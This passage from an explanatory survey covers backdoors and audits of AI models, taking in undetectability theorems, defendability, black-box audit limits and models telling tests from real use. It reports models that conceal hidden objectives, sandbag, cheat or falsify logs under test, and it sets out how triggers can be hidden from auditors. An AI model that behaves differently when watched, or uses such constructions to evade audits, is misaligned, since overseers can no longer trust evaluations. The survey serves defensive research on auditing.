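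Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a proof for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A successful auditor would solve Sparse PCA, the problem of telling plain random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. The evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from another conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can detect a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

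Both white-box proofs depend on a layer whose weights stay random. Developers usually train such weights, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, implemented the attack with two ordinary Python libraries, showing that it needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between clean and backdoored models. These tests add little support to the theorem, because they are only a few of the distinguishers it covers. By default, the tests also used an approximation to the distribution in the proof, and Collins and colleagues did not reproduce the link to lattice problems.

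### Undetectable even with unlimited time

The definition doesn't cover whether the backdoor gives its owner any real power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for random Fourier features it gives none, because anyone can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the secret key does. The firm's classifiers are indistinguishable from honest ones, which were already easy to fool.

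Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also measure how much more the holder of the key can do than anyone else. Their theorem covers networks of any depth whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m with fixed random weights, whose later layers stretch or shrink distances only by a bounded factor, and whose inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. Given any input, the holder of the key can find a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close without the key.

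The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks in this theorem is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Total variation distance is the largest advantage any distinguisher can achieve, however long it runs. If n is 10,000 times m, √(m/n) is 0.01, an advantage too small to help an auditor.

An auditor with unlimited time could find every pair of inputs that collides, but it still could not win, because honest networks contain such pairs too. The dishonest trainer's advantage is that it knows one of these pairs, and examining the network cannot reveal whether the trainer knows one.

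The same reasoning limits which behaviours a statistically undetectable backdoor can hide. If the distance is ε and a backdoored model has some property with probability p, then an honest model has it with probability at least p − ε. A backdoor therefore cannot be statistically undetectable if it adds a behaviour that honest training almost never produces. To hide such a behaviour from an auditor who has the weights, a red team must rely on the limits of the auditor's computing power.

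### What each theorem counts as clean

The auditor's task in these theorems depends on which clean models it has to tell the backdoored ones from.

| Models covered | Clean models | Limit on the auditor's advantage | Assumption behind the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier, with queries only | Results of honest training | Negligible | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Results of honest training | Negligible | Lattice problems are hard |
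| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Results of honest training | About √(m/n) | None |
| Image classifiers that are already trained | One trained classifier plus random noise | Tends to zero at an unknown rate | Sparse PCA is hard |

Honest training is the natural comparison when a customer has specified the training procedure, as the bank did. But using it limits the white-box theorems to unusual networks, in which the exact distribution of some weights under honest training is known. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a large language model that a developer has trained once.

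One way around this is to change the honest models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) used obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing its behaviour, to obtain white-box undetectability for a class of neural networks and language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the honest models in that work must also contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem is therefore compatible with an auditor having good reason to be suspicious of an obfuscated circuit in an ordinary language model.

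The last row of the table comes from Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. They wanted a white-box theorem for image classifiers used in practice, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their clean models are copies of one trained classifier with random noise added to some of the weights. The backdoored models contain the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal. An auditor who could tell the two apart could also solve Sparse PCA.

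Choudhary and colleagues argue that constructing the clean models artificially is not a limitation. They reason that the added noise is too small to change the classifier's answers, so any sound detector must call the noisy copies clean. Their proof that the answers stay the same covers only inputs that the original classifies by a sufficient margin. In their experiments, the noisy copy agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs.

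The argument applies to a detector that has to be right about every conceivable model, but an auditor only needs to be right about the models they encounter. If honest developers never publish models with this kind of noise, an auditor who flags the noise will catch the backdoored models and never accuse an honest developer. In the theorem's game, the same auditor would also flag all the clean models and have an advantage of zero. An auditor who has a copy of the original can find the changed weights by comparing the two models. The theorem leaves open whether anyone could recognise the noise without the original.

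The theorem is also asymptotic, meaning it shows that the auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider but gives no figure for any actual network. Choudhary and colleagues explain that a figure would require a more precise version of the conjecture behind Sparse PCA, and that known algorithms already rule out a negligible bound.

In the experiments, the noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the backdoor lowered it by up to about nine. In the worst case, average accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. An auditor who knew the original model's accuracy could have detected many of these models by testing them on ordinary photographs. For vision transformers, the loss was under 1.5 points. Three published detectors that look for triggers had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the classifiers.

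*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, another 2026 paper on modern classifiers, reports experiments in which its backdoor withstood several defences, according to Bogdanov and colleagues.

### A game that the defender can win

Christiano and colleagues' game, described in the previous section, avoids these impossibility results because its detector judges an input along with the function. The attacker must take both the original function and the backdoored one from a class F. The attacker also chooses a distribution of inputs D, from which the referee draws the trigger. The two functions may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

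The detector has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random from D. A method that predicts f correctly on nearly all inputs from D therefore also predicts it correctly on nearly all triggers. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input that the method gets wrong.

How well the detector can do depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class F, which measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible pattern of outputs on them. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a threshold function outputs 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for the rest. The class of threshold functions shatters any set of one number, because the threshold can be placed below or above it. It shatters no set of two, because no threshold function outputs 1 for the smaller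 number and 0 for the larger. Its VC dimension is therefore 1.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class of VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) stands for dε up to a constant factor. If the detector has unlimited time, it can therefore approach certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To see why it can do no better, suppose that D is uniform over d inputs that the class shatters, and that the original function's answers on them are random. The class contains a function for every pattern of answers on these inputs, so the attacker can flip only the answer on the trigger, which changes one answer in d. The new answers are as random as the old ones, so the detector cannot tell whether the function was changed.

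For the other direction, the detector records the suspect function's outputs on random inputs and uses these examples to predict the original function's output on the input under test. If the prediction differs from the suspect function's actual output, the input may be a trigger. Some of the examples may come from inputs that the attacker altered, so the detector uses only about 1/(5ε) examples at a time, which keeps all of them unaltered at least 80% of the time. It then repeats the procedure with new examples and takes a majority vote.

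The steps of the proof give a failure rate of at most about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of answers the backdoor alters. For a class of VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that alters one answer in a million, this bound is 1.5%. VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights, so the guarantee is weaker for large networks. If a network's VC dimension were ten billion, the bound would stay at 1.5% only if the backdoor altered at most one answer in ten trillion.

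A rarer trigger is harder to find by querying, but the detector here already has the suspicious input. Rarity helps the detector in this case because a smaller ε leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

### When the defender has limited time

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time detector can reach any desired confidence whenever ε is below one over some polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ.

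An efficient learning algorithm can provide such a detector by replacing the slow prediction method. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, produce a close approximation to it. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable.

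The converse fails, at least if every program can consult a random oracle, a shared source of random answers. Christiano and colleagues took a class of 2ⁿ functions whose answers come from this oracle. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, because their answers follow no pattern. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a second function close enough to the first. The researchers conjecture that a similar class exists without the oracle if one-way functions exist.

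That defence succeeds only because the rules leave the attacker no way to plant a backdoor. In a variation, each function may have one listed exception, an input on which it gives a special answer. The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, but the detector only has to check whether the input is the listed exception.

Boolean circuits of polynomial size can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues proved that this class is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions exist and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such an obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was the original.

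The proof moves from the clean case to the backdoored case in small steps, like the argument for 100-bit messages in the first section. One step replaces a circuit with another that behaves the same way, and the obfuscator hides the swap. The next step flips the answer on the trigger. This change is also hidden, because the answers come from a function that looks random to anyone without its key. Since each step is hidden, no efficient detector can tell the two cases apart noticeably better than by guessing.

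This backdoor changes the answer on one of 2ⁿ inputs, so a detector with unlimited time would almost always win. As with the pseudorandom generator in the first section, the evidence exists but takes too long to find.

### Defence without learning

Decision trees allow a much faster defence than learning does. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right on its value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the result. Christiano and colleagues assume that inputs are uniformly random and that the tree has polynomially many leaves. Their detector follows the input through the tree once and flags it if the leaf is unusually deep.

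Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of the answers. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The two trees give different answers on every input that matches the trigger on all the bits tested along both paths. These inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total, so a + b must be at least 60.

A random input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The chance that the trigger lands deeper than 20 in the original tree is therefore at most 1,000/2²¹, or about 0.05%. In all other cases, b is at least 40. In a clean tree, the chance that a random input reaches a leaf that deep is less than one in a billion, so the detector hardly ever raises a false alarm.

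Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer. The defence may be hard to extend. Thomas Read found a formula made of AND and OR gates that defeats one possible test, which flags inputs that put some gate in an unusual state. The formula differs from a much simpler one on only one input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. Auditors who look for rare activations in a neural network could have the same problem.

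Nobody has yet found a natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists this as an open problem in its Alignment Project. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the project's research agenda, calls it a central theoretical challenge for defence against backdoors. Christiano and colleagues suggest one candidate, the class of polynomial-size circuits with logarithmic depth, in which a signal passes through few gates on its way to the output. This class is not efficiently learnable if the number-theoretic problem of computing discrete cube roots is hard, but nobody knows whether it is efficiently defendable.

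Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are absent. A defence based on learning is unsatisfying here because a similar learning process produced the deceptive system. A defence that identifies how the system detects that it is in training would be more likely to succeed.

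### From rare triggers to language models

Both the negative and the positive theorems are hard to apply to audits of language models. The negative theorems apply only to behaviour that almost never appears without the key. The invented audit claim in the previous section required models to act on their hidden objective in at least 5% of test scenarios. None of the negative theorems applies to such a model, because an auditor who ran similar scenarios would soon see it do things that clean models do not.

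They are also existence results. They show that some red team can defeat every auditor in certain settings, but not how often such hidden behaviour occurs or whether ordinary training would ever produce it. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits. They find it more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard for people to understand.

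How a behaviour gets into a model also affects whether it can be detected. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a red team that can influence a model only through its training labels. The red team has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and the labels teach the model to follow it. Kaneko observes that a training procedure that can install the rule from labelled examples is also a method of learning the rule. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model follows it. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, training cannot install it.

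Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together as the number of examples grew. With the rule designed to be cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The theorem assumes that the defender has examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an auditor with a suspect model usually lacks. Kaneko also says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The result may therefore be more useful after an incident, when investigators have some triggers to study, than before a release.

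The theorem does not apply to red teams that can set the weights directly or control the random numbers used in training. The constructions behind the white-box theorems require one of these abilities. Under the invented claim, red teams could finetune a model they were given but not edit its weights by hand, which would exclude all of those constructions. This kind of rule weakens the claim because a dishonest developer would not be bound by it, but it suits an audit meant to find behaviour that arose by accident.

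The positive results assume restrictions that real cases may not meet. Christiano and colleagues note that a deceptive model need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. The cues it responds to would depend on its architecture and training data. On the other hand, a developer's own auditors may have the full training record, which the detector in the game lacks. Someone with the original key to the obfuscated circuit could easily recognise the trigger, so more information about how a model was made could make an impossible task easy.

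### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

A developer who cannot show that an audit would detect a backdoor may still be able to show that no backdoor would work. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to do this.

The first is to verify the training. A firm can use cryptographic methods to prove to a customer that it ran a particular computation correctly. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. The customer could supply the random numbers, the firm could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

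Proving that training was honest takes considerably more work than the training itself. The customer must also specify a fixed training procedure, so the proof does not help a customer who relies on the firm's expertise to design the training. If honest training can lead to a hidden objective, the proof does not protect against one.

The customer could instead train the model further to try to damage the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because any neural network has an equivalent that is one layer deeper, larger by a constant factor, and never changed by gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer who wanted to adapt the model would probably notice that training had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

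Choudhary and colleagues tried this defence on their own backdoor by training the classifiers further on 1% of the original data. In one case, the share of triggered images that the classifier assigned to the attacker's category fell from 60.8% to 21.9%, but in two others it stayed at 99% or more.

Another approach is to add noise when the model is used. Instead of the model's output h(x), the customer uses h̃(x), the average output over many copies of x with random noise of standard deviation σ added. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues show that for any two inputs x and y

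|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. A small change to the input can therefore change the averaged output only slightly. This holds for every model, however its maker designed it, so the customer does not need to know whether it has a backdoor.

More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. The average error can grow by up to 2Lσ√d, where d is now the number of values in the input and L measures how quickly the correct answer changes as the input changes. An attacker who knows σ can also design a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input.

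The guarantee can be very weak. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the average error at most triples. If that error starts at 0.1, the averaged output moves by no more than a quarter when the input moves by up to 0.0065 · d^(1/4), where d is the number of values in the input. For a million values, this distance is about 0.2, which is less than the input moves when a single value changes from 0 to 1. The method also needs inputs whose correct answer doesn't change when a little noise is added, so it suits images better than written prompts.

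More recent work tries to recover the correct answers without deciding whether the model has a backdoor. As Christiano and colleagues report, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) studied a defender who can only query a suspect model and must produce answers that are accurate on average. They found efficient methods for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For another mathematically simple class, their defender can produce an entire clean model. Language models are far more complicated than any of these functions.

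## How much can an audit learn from a model's answers alone?

Many audits are black-box, meaning the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers. What such an audit can find depends first on how often the auditor's prompts trigger the bad behaviour.

Suppose a model behaves badly on a share ε of test prompts, and the auditor draws m prompts independently. Each prompt misses the behaviour with probability 1 − ε, so they all miss it with probability

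(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−mε)

If a model answers a fraction ε of prompts badly, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε independently sampled prompts to keep the chance of seeing no bad answers below η. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and η = 0.05, that is ln(20) · 10⁶, or about three million prompts. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million similar prompts a day would give about 100 bad answers.

If clean models never behave this way, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ is also the auditor's advantage. At ε = 10⁻⁶, it is about 0.1 for 100,000 prompts and 0.63 for a million. These figures assume that the draws are independent and that the auditor recognises every bad answer. With a grader that spots only half of the bad answers, the auditor needs twice as many prompts for the same advantage. If the prompts are a thousand rewordings of one question, they may reveal little more than asking it once.

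### Rare in tests, common in use

A behaviour can also be far more common in use than in tests. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Vishal Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. In his setup, a trigger appears with probability at most ε in tests and at least δ in use. On every other input, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. The auditor has to estimate the average harm in use. L is the extra harm the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

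Srivastava first considers a passive auditor, who draws m test prompts at random. Whatever method this auditor uses, the expected error for either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

The theorem's bound holds because, with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, no trigger turns up and the auditor sees the same answers from both models. The true harms differ by at least δL, so any single estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 on average over the two models. This argument gives a bound twice as large as the theorem's.

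If ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the unsafe model does harm on at least a fifth of real prompts and the safe one never does. After 100,000 test prompts, an auditor still has a 90.5% chance of having seen no trigger, and by the theorem, the error is at least 0.2/4 × 0.905 = 0.045. An auditor who could draw prompts from real use would need only 14 for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger.

### Auditors who choose their questions

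An adaptive auditor can use each answer to choose the next prompt, and need not keep to the test distribution. Srivastava defeats this auditor by scattering the triggers. A secret random function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. Every new prompt then hits a trigger with probability ε, however cleverly the auditor chooses it. The expected error is at least

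(εL/4) · (1 − mε)

This bound contains ε where the passive bound has δ, a large difference. As Srivastava remarks, scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in tests, so this construction cannot produce a behaviour that is rare in one and common in the other. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error is about two in ten million. An auditor who reported zero harm without running any tests would be off by only one in a million on average. The construction is more informative about detection. The two models' answers differ only if a prompt hits a trigger, so no auditor's advantage can exceed mε, which is 0.1 for 100,000 prompts.

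Triggers can be rare in an adaptive auditor's prompts and common in use only if someone knows where they are. Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to reverse only with a secret called the trapdoor. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves if f(π) = x. Random test inputs almost never satisfy this condition. In use, an accomplice with the trapdoor computes the right π for every x, so every input is a trigger and δ = 1. Srivastava proves that an efficient black-box auditor without the trapdoor has only negligible advantage.

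The proof requires that the auditor cannot compute f at all. As Srivastava acknowledges, an auditor who could would pick any π, compute x = f(π), submit the pair and see the bad behaviour at once. But if the model and the accomplice can share a secret, they don't need a trapdoor, because a random 128-bit password attached to every real prompt would work just as well. No amount of computing power would help an auditor who can send only a limited number of prompts. The signature-based backdoor in the previous section gives a stronger result, because knowing how to check a signature does not help the auditor forge one.

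### What the bounds assume

All these bounds assume that the safe and unsafe models agree exactly on inputs without a trigger. A model with a hand-built trigger check can meet this condition, but training in a hidden behaviour may also change a model's answers to other inputs. Suppose it raises the frequency of a harmless quirk from 1% to 1.5% of ordinary answers. An auditor who knows the normal rate and knows to count this quirk needs only about 5,300 prompts to tell the models apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Srivastava extends the bounds to models whose answers on triggers differ only partly from safe ones, but still assumes exact agreement elsewhere. He also notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary training produces such triggers.

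Srivastava also considers an auditor with a white-box probe, a program that reads the model's internals and reports whether a trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which makes it an advantage. To estimate the harm in use to within ±r with probability 1 − η, it suffices, according to the theorem, to collect

(18/(γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

samples from use and as many from tests. For 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 5.5. The base figure of 18 million for a perfect probe and r = 0.001 therefore grows to about 99 million.

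An auditor who has samples from real use may not need the probe. If the harm is visible in the answers, the auditor can run the model on those samples and average the harm. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses, shows that ln(2/η)/(2r²) samples, or about 1.8 million, are enough.

The theorem's proof also makes a mistake in correcting for the errors of an imperfect probe. Suppose that 1% of inputs are triggers, that the model does harm on all of them and on no others, and that the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs. The true average harm is 1%, but the proof's estimate converges to −0.8%.

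### The model as distinguisher

A trigger does not have to be a password. It could be anything that suggests a prompt comes from a real user, such as a messy code base or an unfinished sentence. A model that responds to such signs is playing an indistinguishability game of its own:

1. The referee tosses a fair coin.
2. Depending on the result, the model receives a prompt from a test or one from real use.
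3. The model guesses "test" or "use".

Its advantage is

Adv = Pr[guesses "test" | test] − Pr[guesses "test" | use]

Like a cipher designer, the auditor now wants the distinguisher to fail. If the model misbehaves whenever it classifies a prompt as real use, then ε is the share of test prompts it misclassifies as use, δ is the share of real prompts it classifies correctly, and its advantage is δ − ε.

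If a program can recognise a bad behaviour, a low advantage limits how much more often the model can show that behaviour in use than in tests. This is because a guesser can run the program and answer "use" when it finds the behaviour and "test" when it doesn't. The guesser's advantage is the rate of misbehaviour in use minus the rate in tests. If no efficient guesser has an advantage above 0.05, a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests can misbehave on at most 6% of real prompts. That limit could be good enough for flattery, but not for a behaviour that would be disastrous even if it occurred on only one in a million prompts.

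But a single advantage figure can mislead. Suppose one model guesses "use" on 1% of tests and 91% of real prompts. Its advantage is 0.9, yet 300 random tests have a 95% chance of catching it. A more cautious model guesses "use" on one test in a million and on 10% of real prompts. Its advantage is 0.1, but the same chance of catching it takes about three million tests. A misbehaving model can escape detection in a long audit if it almost never mistakes a test for real use, even if it misses most of its opportunities to misbehave in real use.

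### Normative indistinguishability

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyses the extreme case, in which no number of tests would help. Two hypotheses about a model, such as that it is aligned and that it complies only under test conditions, are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same probabilities to everything the auditor can observe. Santos-Grueiro calls the resulting problem normative indistinguishability. His theorem states that if models can respond to signs of a test, good results show only that a model belongs to the class of models that comply in such tests, not that it is aligned.

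The result holds only if the range of possible models includes some that behave differently outside the test, and the auditor can observe only behaviour. Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests can still find faults and measure how a model behaves under the conditions tested.

His definitions are also all-or-nothing. A model counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal that carries even a little information about the test. The distinguishing game adds a number, the model's advantage, so an auditor can ask whether it is 0.01 or 0.9.

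Santos-Grueiro finetuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary finetuning was enough to create this dependence on open signals, but an auditor could have exposed it by removing those signals from some of the tests.

### Can current models tell?

Among recent measurements, *EvalDetectBench* (2026) comes closest to this game. Twelve models judged whether transcripts came from evaluations or from deployment. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Frontier models scored well above chance, and the four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. For a typical ROC curve, an AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a best advantage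 between about 0.37 and 0.6. AUROC is a poor guide to how rarely a cautious model would mistake a test for real use.

A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave scores of at most 0.05 when asked about the task's motivation and above 0.89 when asked about its origin.

Other researchers count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the o3 model through a stage of training that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no alignment training. When given alignment tests, o3 mentioned such a test in its reasoning 2% of the time at the start of this stage and 20.6% at the end. The researchers still found it hard to establish whether the model believed it was in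 an alignment test, partly because it used words like "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably.

A falling count can also be ambiguous. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, later training cut reasoning about grading and oversight from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had begun to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading and oversight.

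Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much. These rates do not give an advantage either, because they come only from audits. Calculating an advantage would also require the rate at which the same method finds awareness of a test in real use.

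Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured a score of 60% for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. That score raises the same question of how often the model would mistake real use for a test.

### Does it change what they do?

A model that recognises a test might still behave as it does elsewhere. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did better in real use, whereas models that behave well only when tested would be expected to do worse there.

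Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between the two was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model can therefore do poorly because it misunderstands the test, so evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is as well as better.

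peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a stronger effect in the other direction. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat, and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went only from 57% to 53%. If one reads honest work as a guess that the line is present, the two models have advantages of 0.27 and 0.04. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a bare announcement has little effect.

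Some evaluators already discount their own results for this reason. In September 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra much more often mentioned being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour did "not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction.

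### Making tests look like use

Auditors can lower a model's advantage by making the two kinds of prompt more alike. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, meaning whether test results carry over to other settings. Besides fixed tests, the company uses monitoring, adversarial audits and simulated deployment.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, keep everything up to a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Models showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. This is evidence that the model's advantage is small, though a model that recognised the simulation without showing it would produce the same result.

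The team also checked its forecasts after release. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, it looked at kinds of prohibited content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model.

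Even with realistic prompts, an audit needs many replies to detect rare behaviour. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misalignment at about 0.003% of traffic. By the formula at the start of this section, an audit needs about 100,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that common, and three million for one that appears once in a million replies. Old conversations also cannot contain a password that an accomplice will start sending only after the release.

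## What happened when auditing games were played?

Researchers have been playing auditing games with language models since 2025. The games differ in who built the models, whether any of the models were clean, and what the auditors had to do to win. Each game specifies only some parts of the formal game.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make systematic mistakes, which a language model can learn to exploit. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit such mistakes. It had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and the red team had trained it to conceal the reason.

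Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams of human auditors who investigated this model detected the objective. The team that failed could only query the model and had no access to its training data. A single failure can't show whether that team needed the data, needed the weights or was just unlucky.

All four teams examined the same model, which had a hidden objective, so the game has no false positive rate and nobody can calculate an advantage from it. The three successes are still informative because the auditors had to name the objective, and a blind guess would almost never identify such an unusual one.

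Human auditors cannot play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. A system that ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings succeeded 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning, which fits the failure of the human team that had neither. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so both success rates may be higher than they would be on a new game.

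Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from one that anyone can download (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They tried two black-box methods that Marks and colleagues had used. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. In the other, the model continues a text about "the assistant" in the third person. On the original model, these methods had revealed something about the reward-model mistakes in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. At the higher rate, 25 independent samples give a 95% chance of at least one revealing answer. On the replica, both rates were close to zero after it was trained not to confess. The two models had the same kind of objective, so specifying only the objective in an audit claim does not establish how hard it is to find.

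### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues did include clean models in their game, whose rules are in the second section. The table shows how confident the team of three or four auditors was that each model was sandbagging. The auditors could train the models only in the last 80 hours.

| Model | What it was | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
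| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

If any confidence above 50% counts as an accusation, the rates for the two phases are as follows:

- Without training, they caught Oak and accused all three benign models. The true positive rate is 1/2, the false positive rate is 3/3, and the advantage is −0.5.
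- With training, they caught Cedar, let Oak go and cleared only Maple. The true positive rate is again 1/2, the false positive rate is 2/3, and the advantage is about −0.17.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly at first, and then two. Someone who called every model clean without examining any would have got three right. Reversing the auditors' first verdicts would have given an advantage of 0.5, but five verdicts are too few to show that the auditors were reliably wrong.

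The rule for winning probably distorted these figures. To win, the auditors had to give at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign one. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence, because giving a sandbagging model 80% would have lost them the game, just as 20% would. Two of the final figures are 49%, just under the limit for a benign model.

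Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, where the auditors were 75% confident in the first phase that it was sandbagging. They were 92% confident that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, but it wasn't.

### What misled the auditors

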